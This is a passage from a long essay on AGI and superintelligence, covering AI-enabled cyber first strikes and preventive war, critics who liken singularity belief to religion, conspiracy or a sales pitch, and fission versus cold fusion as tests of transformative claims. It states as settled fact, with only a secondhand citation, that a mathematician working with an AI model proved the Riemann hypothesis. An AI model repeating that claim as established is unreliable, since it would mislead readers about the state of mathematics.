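A splendid strike would also require the attacker's advantage to last. Anthropic first gave a version of Mythos to dozens of organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers used them. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* reports that OpenAI was about six months from a comparable model. That lead is short, but possibly long enough for one attack. A hardware advantage could last longer. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that more computing power improves a model's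 performance on complex cyber tasks, so a country with many more chips could stay ahead even after its rivals had equally good software.

The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* argues that Mythos favours attackers, for a period that is hard to estimate. Travis Veillon, a former marine who works for the US Army Corps of Engineers, agrees that attackers have the advantage in Small Wars Journal's *Claude Mythos Preview and the Erosion of Cyber Defense* (2026), because defenders must secure whole systems and an attacker needs only one way in. But he expects permanent low-level interference, "not a decisive cyber strike". Fuel would go to the wrong place because supply records were wrong, and commanders would hesitate because they no longer trusted their screens.

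This is a personal forecast, but Fearon had reached a similar view by a different argument. A general who suspects that an enemy has hacked the army's computers can't be confident that any complicated operation will work. If both sides worry about this, both may be slower to attack. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* raises the more dangerous case, in which Ukraine has Mythos and Russia does not. No war has yet tested such a one-sided advantage.

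The most important military systems are the hardest to reach. Weisiger says that AGI would have no reliable way into computers that are cut off from outside networks. Isolation can fail, as when the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010. But that damage was temporary and limited to one plant, whereas a disarming strike would have to succeed nearly everywhere at once. For communications that cannot be cut off, Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. Codebreaking cannot defeat such tables if the codes are as long as the messages, kept secret and never reused.

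The 2026 findings therefore make a damaging first strike in cyberspace more likely and strengthen Fearon's exception for conventional war. They give much less support to the idea that a strike could leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate.

### A war over a weapon that may not exist

Countries could still fight over a decisive weapon even if nobody can build one. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the same collection as Fearon that peace depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. He mainly worries about preventive attack, in which one state uses force to stop or slow a rival's progress, perhaps by targeting data centres, chip factories or researchers.

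A simple model shows why belief matters so much. Let p be the chance, in the leaders' view, that a rival will get a decisive weapon, and q the chance that an attack would prevent it. Let L be the loss they expect if the rival succeeds and C the cost of attacking. An attack looks worthwhile if

p × q × L > C.

If L is 100, C is 20 and q is one half, leaders will favour an attack once they think the weapon is more than 40% likely. Leaders who put the probability at 50% would see a reason to attack even if the true probability were zero, because the formula uses their estimate rather than the true value.

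The formula also shows what might restrain them. Mueller groups the options into protecting the targets, threatening retaliation and offering reassurance, which roughly correspond to lowering q, raising C and lowering L. If better protection cut q to one fifth in the example, an attack would not look worthwhile even to leaders who were certain the weapon was coming. Threats work less well against sabotage or hacking, because the victim may not know whom to punish. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. One advantage of this approach is that rivals need not agree about what AGI can do.

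RAND's role-playing exercises offer some evidence that beliefs affect decisions in this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who expected AGI to give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. The finding is only suggestive, because people in an exercise do not have to live with a real war.

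An incident in 2026 showed how a mistaken belief can lead towards force. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The mistake did not concern AGI, but estimates of a rival's AI progress could be just as wrong and much harder to check.

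Experts disagree about whether faster progress would make such mistakes more or less dangerous. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, so a quicker and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that racing makes companies and governments neglect safety. Openness would reduce that uncertainty at any speed, but governments that believe in a decisive weapon have a strong reason to hide their work. In a video accompanying his testimony, Mitre himself advised the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", a search that a rival might take as a sign that one was near.

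China might also have little interest in attacking. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let American companies reach AGI first, copy the results and put them to better use. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that rivals can already copy the logic of publicly released American models without breaking into the Pentagon's systems. If copying takes months, it is much easier than going to war, and would leave the first country to build a superintelligence little time to use its advantage.

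## The charge that the singularity is a faith, a conspiracy theory or a sales pitch

If leaders might start a war over a weapon that may never exist, their reasons for believing in it matter. Some critics think people expect a singularity for reasons that have little to do with evidence. They compare the belief to a religion, a conspiracy theory or a sales pitch for AI companies.

Explaining why someone believes a claim does not show that the claim is false. Philosophers call the assumption that it does the genetic fallacy. A man may believe his house is on fire because of a nightmare, and the house may really be burning. But once his neighbours learn that the nightmare is his only reason, his alarm is no longer evidence of a fire. Each comparison therefore counts most against people who have no other grounds for their belief.

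### Religion in disguise

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, has worked out the religious comparison in the most detail. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) traces the hopes of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec to ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 1 Enoch and the Book of Revelation. Those texts describe a world ruled by evil, which God will soon replace with a perfect kingdom. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) lists four parallels.

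| Ancient apocalyptic belief | Version in Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Good and evil divide the world | Mind is separate from body, as software is from hardware |
| The faithful suffer while evil rules | People learn slowly, forget and die |
| God will create a glorious new world | Intelligent machines will spread through the universe |
| The faithful will live forever in purified bodies | People will upload their minds and live forever |

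Neither man hid the resemblance to religion. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote that a new religion was needed. Both expected that powerful computers would one day simulate dead people closely enough to count as bringing them back.

The best-known version of the charge, that the singularity is "the Rapture for nerds", began as a joke. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces the phrase to a character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture, God will carry the faithful up to heaven. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross later gave a comic novel nearly the same title. *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, raises the more serious problem that if nobody can see past a singularity, any vision of what follows is as good as any other.

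The religious pattern fits Kurzweil and Moravec much better than it fits Good or Vinge. Good argued that machines could design better machines, but he promised nobody eternal life in that argument, and Vinge thought the human era would end. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an extract from a later book, Geraci reserves "apocalyptic" for beliefs in which a better world follows the end of this one. By that definition, a forecast that superintelligence will kill everyone is not apocalyptic.

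Geraci also claims that these hopes result from the long influence of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. His evidence is mostly the resemblance between the hopes and that belief, plus a comparison with Japan. Shinto priests there held ceremonies for some of the first factory robots, and Japanese writers on robotics have not generally promised a machine paradise. That fits his account, but one country is a small sample.

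Another, simpler explanation is that most people dislike illness, ageing and death, so any promise to end them will sound religious. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, Farrell (2025) finds the same wishes among Renaissance alchemists. The Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II spent heavily on their search for the Philosopher's Stone, which was supposed to make gold and prolong life.

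Geraci is more convincing on the influence of these ideas. Kurzweil spoke to Congress while it considered a 2003 law on nanotechnology research, and a congressional committee discussed the Singularity in a 2007 report. In a survey that Geraci promoted on robotics websites, 30% of enthusiasts had read at least one book of this kind. But many people at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, told him they had never discussed such claims. Geraci thinks the promises matter "whether or not they are plausible", so most of his research does not require them to be false.

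In a 2018 essay, *Engineering Prophecies*, he pointed out that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true and concluded that there is little reason to trust the latest one. He conceded that Kurzweil and Moravec have better evidence than a dream, because they can point to measurable progress.

The argument from past failures is legitimate, but its strength depends on how often true predictions also attract religious language. Suppose someone gives a singularity a 20% chance before noticing its resemblance to religion, and that 90% of false predictions on this scale attract religious language, compared with 60% of true ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the original odds of one to four by 60/90, which gives odds of one to six, or a probability of about 14%. These percentages are invented, but true predictions would surely attract some religious language.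 The first atomic bomb worked, and J. Robert Oppenheimer had named its test Trinity, apparently with a religious poem by John Donne in mind.

Religious motives can help people build something real, whether or not the beliefs behind them are true. Farrell recalls the sociologist Max Weber's theory that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work hard and accumulate capital, which helped start the modern economy. He suggests that hopes of immortality may likewise have helped produce AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative and expensive.

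In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) goes much further than Geraci. Because warnings about AI resemble older prophecies, Thelot concludes that they matter less for policy and are more interesting as a sign of repressed ancient anxieties. This is a nearly pure case of the genetic fallacy. A government deciding whether to regulate AI needs to know what the models can do, and it can learn almost nothing about that from the history of prophecy.

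### Lindsay's principle of explosion

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, adds an argument from logic. Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and war at the Georgia Institute of Technology, compares talk of AGI to prophecies of the end times, in which a godlike machine saves the faithful and destroys everyone else. He then argues that the stories rest on contradictions, and that contradictory premises let believers reach any conclusion they like. Logicians call this the principle of explosion:

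1. Assume that a statement P is both true and false.
2. Because P is true, "P or Q" is true, whatever Q is.
3. Because P is false, "P or Q" can be true only if Q is true.
4. So Q is true.

Q could be "AI will cure every disease" or "the moon is made of cheese". In standard logic the steps are valid and the error is in accepting the premises, though Lindsay calls the principle a fallacy.

All his examples of contradiction come from one book, which Henry Kissinger wrote at the end of his life with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and others. In it, they predict that AI will help determine the order of the world and also be destabilising. They expect leaders to lose trust in their best intelligence reports, while machines learn to kill with great precision.

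These statements don't contradict one another, though they are in tension. Nuclear weapons shaped the world order after 1945 and also threatened to destroy it. An army can aim its missiles perfectly and still be wrong about the enemy's plans. It is also consistent to predict that AI will bring either paradise or extinction, just as a surgeon can warn that an operation may cure or kill the patient.

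Chalmers's argument for superintelligence uses none of the book's premises, so it would stand even if the book were full of contradictions. Lindsay's point works better against individual believers. Someone who says both that nothing can be known about life after the singularity and that people will live forever in it is contradicting themselves.

### Conspiracy thinking

Heaven (2025), a journalist who has covered AI for more than ten years, compares AGI to a conspiracy theory in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, in MIT Technology Review. He says such a theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive its own failures, a better future that depends on uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of escape from the horrors of this world, and he finds all three in talk about AGI. He admits that AGI is not exactly a conspiracy theory and that the field's real results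 are often astonishing.

The comparison lacks a conspiracy. People who believe in a plot usually think that powerful people are hiding something, but AI companies announce their plans for AGI publicly. Near the end of his article, Heaven proposes that the "puppet masters" may be the executives who promote AGI most. But a public campaign to raise money is better described as a sales pitch.

Heaven's evidence about definitions is stronger. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had suggested "artificial general intelligence" to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. Legg told Heaven that he had no especially clear definition in mind and did not think he needed one. In 2023, Legg and others at Google DeepMind reviewed existing definitions. Some required a machine to be able to learn, some to be able to make money, and some to have a body.

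Heaven also thinks that believers protect their forecasts from bad news. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, told him about a group in Arizona whose members considered themselves immortal. When some of them died, including two founders, the rest decided that every death was a kind of suicide, so no death could count against the belief. Heaven sees a milder version in the response to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025. The model disappointed many enthusiasts, but they postponed their dates for AGI instead of doubting that it would come.

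But a sensible forecaster also postpones a date after a disappointment. The Arizona group's mistake was to remain just as sure after each death. AI forecasters have moved their dates in both directions, and early in 2026 Ajeya Cotra found that her January forecast was already too cautious. Kurzweil has kept the date of 2029 that he chose for human-level AI in 1999, so the wait has shrunk from 30 years to about three.

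In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan argues that since at least the middle of the twentieth century, researchers and futurists have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, and the predicted date has kept moving later. He thinks this suits the industry, because a date a couple of decades off is near enough to justify huge investments and far enough away to postpone accountability.

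People can forecast the same wait year after year in good faith. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, the average wait is 20 years, however long people have already waited. But the chance of such an event not happening in 70 years is 0.95^70, or less than 3%. Anyone who chose 5% in the 1950s should have lowered the figure long ago, unless new evidence had turned up. O'Sullivan is therefore right to criticise people who repeated the same forecast out of habit, but the rapid progress of the past few years is new evidence.

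David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who expects AGI in perhaps five years, told Heaven that he had the matter backwards. In Krueger's view, the article of faith is that AGI won't arrive. He has a point, but the logic partly favours the sceptics. A single machine could refute the claim that AGI will never arrive, but no observation could refute the claim that it will arrive some day, because a believer can always wait longer. The believer's claim is as open to refutation as the sceptic's only when it comes with a date and a definition of AGI.

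### The sales pitch

O'Sullivan's main charge is about power and money. He thinks the question to ask about AGI is "who benefits from making us believe it is" coming, and his answer is the executives who warn that superintelligence might destroy humanity while racing to build it. He argues that the warnings make them look like indispensable guardians and draw attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers who have to keep up with an algorithm.

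O'Sullivan's best example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board, whose duty was to the company's mission rather than its investors, fired Sam Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI, offered to hire them along with Altman. Within days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of saving humanity gives way to profit when the two conflict. The episode is good evidence about who controls OpenAI, but it has no bearing on whether AI can improve itself.

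In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender argue that financial interests also shape the definition of AGI. They compare how AI companies have described it. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no short definition. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. That test is precise, but it measures profit rather than capability. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, but its search engine is not considered AGI.

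Heaven repeats an even more cynical account that an executive at an AI company gave MIT Technology Review. The executive said AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because if it were further off, the company couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street, and if it were closer, there would be no point in joining.

In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Cole Donovan (2025), a former White House science official and longtime supporter of fusion power, compares superintelligence with fusion. He recognises the promise that utopia is one more round of investment away, and writes that in both fields easy promises take money and talent from the difficult engineering.

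Donovan points out that the comparison breaks down because fusion researchers know what they are aiming for. One of their milestones is a reaction that releases more energy than the fuel receives. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California reached a version of it, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment was far from a working power station, but everyone could agree on what had happened and what remained to be done. Donovan thinks nobody knows how to measure a superintelligence in this way.

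Fusion also shows that a technology can be oversold and still be possible. Promises of fusion power have run late for decades, but fusion is physically possible, since it powers the sun. Donovan worries more about the harm such promises do in the meantime. If governments cut climate monitoring or education because they expect a superintelligence to solve those problems soon, the damage remains even if the superintelligence is never built.

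#### People with little to sell

Many people expected superintelligence long before anyone could profit from it. In 1951, when only a handful of electronic computers existed, the mathematician Alan Turing said in a radio broadcast quoted by Heaven that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. Good and Vinge were academics without AI companies to promote. Today Krueger wants development to stop immediately and Yudkowsky wants an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, neither of which would help an AI company sell anything.

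Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, answers that people who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as those who promise salvation, because both make AI seem enormously powerful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly says that those who are most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Some evidence supports this. Yudkowsky reportedly introduced the investor Peter Thiel to DeepMind's founders, and Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

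But people can help an industry by accident without working for it, and a warning that helps the industry can still be correct. The people who warn do have something to gain, as Yudkowsky's latest book was a bestseller, but Hanna and Bender also end their article by recommending their own book. Both sides have interests of this size, and we cannot use them to settle a question about machines.

The charge of self-interest can also become too flexible to test. O'Sullivan thinks the companies' role as guardians requires minimal regulation, while Lindsay thinks they ask for safety regulation because it puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage. Different companies may want different things at different times. But if both supporting and opposing regulation count as proof of self-interest, no behaviour could count against the theory, which is the same complaint critics make about AGI.

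Self-interest matters most when outsiders have to take a company's word. If someone would say AGI was close whether or not it was, their saying so is not evidence. Farrell warns that AI companies have a near monopoly on data about what the most advanced systems can do, and cites research showing that Google DeepMind's papers receive more citations than those of the four most influential universities combined. A computer-checked proof requires no trust in the company whose model found it. METR's study of Anthropic requires some trust, because outsiders made the estimate but Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication. The charge is therefore strongest against claims about unreleased models and future products.

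### Kelly's cargo cult

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made an earlier version of many of these complaints in a 2017 essay that called belief in superhuman AI a cargo cult. The name comes from Pacific island movements in which some people built imitation airstrips after the Second World War, hoping planes would return with goods. Kelly thought people who expected a superintelligence to deliver abundance were waiting for cargo in much the same way.

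The label is only an insult, but the essay also makes factual arguments. Kelly denied that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise without limit. He argued that minds have many different abilities, and that improving one can come at the expense of another. Heaven makes the same point by noting that some Nobel Prize winners play the piano badly. This is a fair objection to ranking mice, people and superintelligences on a single scale. It is a much weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, which requires machines to be good at AI research but not necessarily at other things.

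Kelly also criticised "thinkism", his term for the belief that thinking harder is enough to solve problems such as disease. A 2025 paper that calls AGI an illusion similarly objects to the idea that intelligence has unlimited physical power. Donovan is right that many problems require new observations, but he goes too far when he says that a superintelligence would need "perfect knowledge of the world". Human scientists make discoveries with very imperfect knowledge.

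DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins in minutes or hours, where laboratory work could take months or years. It replaced a great deal of experimental work, but only because it had learned from well over 100,000 shapes that experimenters had measured over several decades. The objection therefore rules out a machine that can do anything by thought alone. A singularity doesn't require such a machine, but proponents of the more modest version still have to estimate how long the remaining experiments would take.

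### How the critics' predictions have fared

Some critics have made claims that are specific enough to check.

| Claim | Year | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most contributors to an *IEEE Spectrum* report, as Geraci describes them: a computer that equals the human brain is centuries away | 2008 | Open, but looks far too cautious |
| Kelly: experts have no measure that shows AI improving exponentially | 2017 | Out of date |
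| Geraci: Moravec's vision is little closer than in the 1980s | 2018 | Out of date for machine intelligence, still fair for uploading |
| Lindsay: the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 is about zero | 2025 | Open |
| Donovan: AI models are bad at mathematics | 2025 | Wrong |
| Donovan: superintelligence will not appear within months | 2025 | Correct so far |

Donovan's remark about mathematics was doubtful even when he made it, because models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad five months earlier. Mollick reported that, within a year of the remark, a mathematician working with an Anthropic model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Donovan's broader doubt, which he puts as a question in his title, has held up better, since there is still no superintelligence a year later.

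In 2018, when Kurzweil was leading a team at Google that worked on suggested replies to emails, Geraci thought the leap from that work to godlike machines was greater than enthusiasts admitted. His view was reasonable, but it aged quickly, because larger language models related to the reply software now prove theorems. Mind uploading, the part of Moravec's vision that most resembles religion, has made far less progress.

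Lindsay's estimate is the boldest claim in the table. He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds people in every area of thought, a very high standard that no system meets. But he compares its chances to those of the planet spontaneously turning into a giant baby. A probability that low, over the 16 years from his article to 2041, needs an extremely strong argument. He admits he has no room for one in a short essay, and relies mainly on the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn". Caring may be necessary for good judgement in war, as Lindsay believes, but nobody has shown that a machine has to care about AI research to do it well.

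These misses show that the critics were not simply reading the evidence while believers followed their hopes. Both groups were forecasting a technology that has repeatedly surprised people. Neither the critics' misses nor Good's missed dates show whether a singularity is coming.

### Definitions that no evidence could refute

The complaint about definitions holds up best. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports that Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, believes superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. He applies the word to collective systems instead of single machines. Altman has described the singularity as under way and, months later, as about to begin. Lindsay thinks AGI will almost certainly not exist in 2041. The three could give these different answers even if they agreed on every fact about today's computers.

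Legg told Heaven that he had thought of "artificial general intelligence" more as a field of study than as a thing. A field can manage without a strict definition, and biology has done well even though biologists have never agreed on a definition of life. But vagueness becomes a problem when someone uses the term to make a promise. An investor who pays for AGI by 2030, or a government that postpones a climate policy because it expects AGI to make the policy unnecessary soon, needs to know what would count as failure.

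Some forecasters already meet this demand. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" for 2027. People could argue about borderline cases, but if companies still depended on human researchers in 2035, the forecast would clearly have failed. It would be unfair to call such a forecast a myth because other people use "AGI" loosely.

Critics should also say what evidence would change their minds. If AGI is impossible because computers don't care about anything, Lindsay should be able to describe what a machine would have to do to show that it cared. Otherwise, a sceptic could keep denying that AI had become AGI, however many tasks it did better than people.

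## How to tell a real transforming technology from a myth

Physicists who thought nobody could release the energy inside atoms changed their minds when they saw evidence, sometimes within hours. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes how Luis Alvarez, a Berkeley physicist, told his colleague J. Robert Oppenheimer in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split in two. Oppenheimer produced a proof that this was impossible. A few hours later he saw the signals from splitting atoms on an oscilloscope, and within minutes he was talking about power and bombs.

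Until that month, the atomic bomb looked much like a wonder-weapon legend. The idea came from a novel, its main advocate wanted secrecy, and the best-known expert had dismissed it. Anyone who rejected every claim with those features would have rejected the atomic bomb too.

### Forty years of speculation

In 1903 the British chemist Frederick Soddy warned that the earth might be a storehouse of explosives waiting for a detonator. Newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston said that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* in 1914, and they later became common in comic strips and magazines. According to Bunk's *How Literature Predicted and Portrayed the Atom Bomb*, even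 Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, at first thought it "a crazy Buck Rogers project", referring to a comic-strip spaceman.

Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, disliked such talk. In April 1914 he told American scientists that Wells's idea did not look promising, because every attempt to change the rate of radioactive decay had failed. He also assured a friend that if atoms could set one another off, they would have done so long ago on a planet this old. In September 1933 he said in a speech that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was talking moonshine. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a short report in the Otago Daily Times, omits that qualification and has him saying that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. But the newspaper did not distort his view by much, because Rutherford also said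 he believed nobody was ever likely to control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially valuable.

His reasoning was sound for the reactions he knew. In 1932 two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. At half a million volts, roughly one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but accelerating the hundred million protons had taken 50 trillion, about three million times as much.

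Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, saw a way around this after reading about the speech. If an atom that absorbs one neutron releases two, those two can hit two more atoms, which release four. After 30 rounds there are more than a billion neutrons. The reaction then produces its own neutrons, so the energy spent on starting it hardly matters.

Szilard did not know of any element that behaved this way. He suspected beryllium and later indium, and was wrong about both. He visited Rutherford to propose a different chain, using charged particles, and said afterwards that he had been "thrown out". He hoped to raise £2,000 to test all 92 elements, but British physicists were unenthusiastic. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the Admiralty to keep it secret. The patent relied partly on kinds of neutron that nobody had found. In December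 1938, after indium had been ruled out, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

An official could reasonably have turned Szilard away in 1934. Like the death-ray inventor Harry Grindell Matthews, Szilard had a secret device, no demonstration and a warning about foreign powers. But unlike Matthews, he could name the missing part and the experiments that would find it if it existed.

### From a missing part to a calculation

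The missing part turned up in Berlin that December, when the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, after bombarding uranium with neutrons. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch, physicists who had fled the Nazis, concluded that the uranium nucleus had split. Their colleague George Placzek did not believe it. According to Physics Today's *Confirmation of nuclear fission*, he suggested that Frisch look for the flying fragments. Frisch began looking on 13 January 1939 and found them before the next morning.

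A team at Columbia University found the fragments on 25 January, without knowing that Frisch already had. *Bohr's Trip to America* lists three more American laboratories that confirmed the result within days, along with Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris. The Columbia team measured the energy of the main fragments at about 175 million electronvolts, which agreed with theory once they allowed for the energy released in other forms. Szilard told the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

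A chain reaction also needed spare neutrons, and for two months nobody knew whether splitting uranium released any. Enrico Fermi therefore had a specific reason for doubt when he answered Leo Szilard's idea with "Nuts!" and then put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, even if 10% was only a guess. Badash and colleagues date the remark to about 1 February 1939, when physicists had confirmed fission but had not yet counted the neutrons. People who worry about AI like to quote this conversation. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an article on the website for Yudkowsky's latest book, asks where Fermi got his figure and suggests that the idea just felt crazy to him. By March Fermi had evidence that uranium did release neutrons, and he agreed for a while to delay publishing his results.

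The article is right that Fermi's first reaction was a poor guide to policy. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that a 10% chance is not remote if people may die of it. The article is also right to reject the argument that a chain reaction must be impossible because the earth has not exploded. Rutherford had relied on that argument, and Frisch reasoned similarly in 1939 that uranium deposits would not exist if a chain reaction were possible.

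| Date | What physicists knew | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Atoms hold enormous energy | Any way to release it faster |
| 1934 | A chain of neutrons might release it | An element that would sustain the chain |
| January 1939 | Uranium splits and releases the expected energy | Proof that splitting releases neutrons |
| April 1939 | Each split releases two or more | Enough of the rare form of uranium that splits most easily |
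| Spring 1940 | By calculation, a fairly small amount might do | A measurement to check the calculation |
| December 1942 | A controlled chain reaction works | The weapon itself |

In 1939, many good physicists still thought an atomic bomb was impractical. Niels Bohr said, "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought nobody could make one. Bohr was nearly right about the effort, since the American project eventually employed more than 100,000 people, but he had not expected any country to make that effort.

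*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* changed British minds with a calculation. Rudolf Peierls, another refugee from Germany, had published a formula for the amount of uranium a chain reaction would require, and he and Frisch put numbers into it. They admitted that nobody had built such a bomb, but said that their conclusions rested mostly on well-established facts. They wrote that the only uncertainty was the amount of uranium. Needing more than they thought would make the work harder, and a small purified sample would settle the question.

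Frisch and Peierls greatly underestimated how much uranium a bomb would need. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives a modern value more than 70 times as large as theirs. They also thought that purifying enough uranium would take several months in the best case, but the first bomb was more than five years away. Still, Reed concluded in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) that their analysis was fundamentally sound, and even the correct amount was far below the tons that others had assumed. Tizard asked for a committee to investigate, and its 1941 report strongly influenced the American programme. Frisch and Peierls could not be members because they were refugees, but the chairman made them consultants.

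The Frisch-Peierls memorandum resembles the claims made for the failed wonder weapons in several ways. Frisch and Peierls called the bomb "practically irresistible", warned that Germany might be building one and asked the government to keep their work secret. Their argument differed in that anyone with the training could check it, because physicists had already published all the theoretical data it used.

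### Discoveries that faded

Physicists at good universities have also announced results that turned out to be wrong. In a 1953 talk, Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, collected examples of honest scientists fooling themselves. General Electric printed the talk as *Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968).

One of them, Bergen Davis, worked at Columbia, where physicists would confirm fission in 1939. In 1929 he and his colleague Arthur Barnes reported that alpha particles captured electrons only at certain exact voltages. Barnes measured this by sitting in the dark and counting faint flashes on a screen. When Langmuir visited, he quietly asked the assistant to change the voltage without telling Barnes. The counts then bore no relation to the voltage, which Barnes immediately blamed on gas in the tube.

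Another case was N-rays, which the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903. He detected them by watching for a dim surface to brighten slightly. The American physicist Robert Wood secretly removed the prism that was supposed to bend the rays, and Blondlot kept measuring the same values.

Langmuir listed six symptoms of pathological science:

- A barely detectable cause produces the effect, and a stronger cause does not make it stronger.
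- The effect stays close to the limit of what anyone can detect.
- The researchers claim great accuracy.
- They propose fantastic theories that contradict experience.
- They answer criticism with excuses invented on the spot.
- Supporters grow to about half of those involved, then dwindle to almost none.

Cold fusion is the usual modern example, and *Pathological Science*, Smoot's page for a physics class, cites it as one. In March 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, chemists at the University of Utah, said that a simple battery-powered cell containing heavy water produced more heat than chemistry could explain. They attributed the heat to nuclear fusion, which normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees. Within hours, laboratories around the world began trying to repeat the experiment.

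A US Department of Energy panel examined the cold fusion results and published its findings in the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989). Most laboratories had found nothing, while some reported intermittent excess heat. The strongest objection was that there were too few fusion products to account for the heat. One watt of fusion power should produce about a trillion atoms of tritium or helium every second, along with radiation that is easier to detect than heat. Pons and Fleischmann had reported a billion times fewer neutrons than their heat required.

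The panel could not rule out cold fusion completely, because even supporters of the idea agreed that the experiment worked only sometimes, for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any failure as one of the times it didn't work. The panel advised against a special research programme but supported modest funding for careful experiments. A second government review in 2004 found the claims no more convincing, as Physics Today's *Cold Fusion Gets Chilly Encore* (2005) reported. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) described a new attempt, with funding from Google, that found no evidence of the effect.

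Fission and cold fusion both began as astonishing claims about nuclear energy that many laboratories could test at once with equipment they already had. Physicists who looked for fission were finding it within about two weeks, with the energy that theory predicted, while cold fusion experiments were still producing contradictory results after eight months. Checking for conflict with accepted theory would not have distinguished the two in advance, since Oppenheimer had "proved" fission impossible.

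### Five tests

These cases suggest five questions to ask about a technology that people expect to change everything.

- **Mechanism:** Have its supporters explained how it would work, so that critics can say which step is doubtful?
- **Repetition:** Can people with no stake in the result obtain it themselves?
- **Growth:** Do partial successes become larger and clearer as methods improve?
- **Forecasts:** Have supporters predicted something by a certain date, or of a certain size, that could turn out wrong?
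- **Agreement:** Does the evidence win over informed doubters and rivals?

A forecast can be useful even if it is wrong. Frisch and Peierls misjudged both the amount of uranium and the time an atomic bomb would require, but they gave figures that later measurements could correct. Supporters who say a weapon will be ready "soon" never have to revise their forecast, because it has no date to check.

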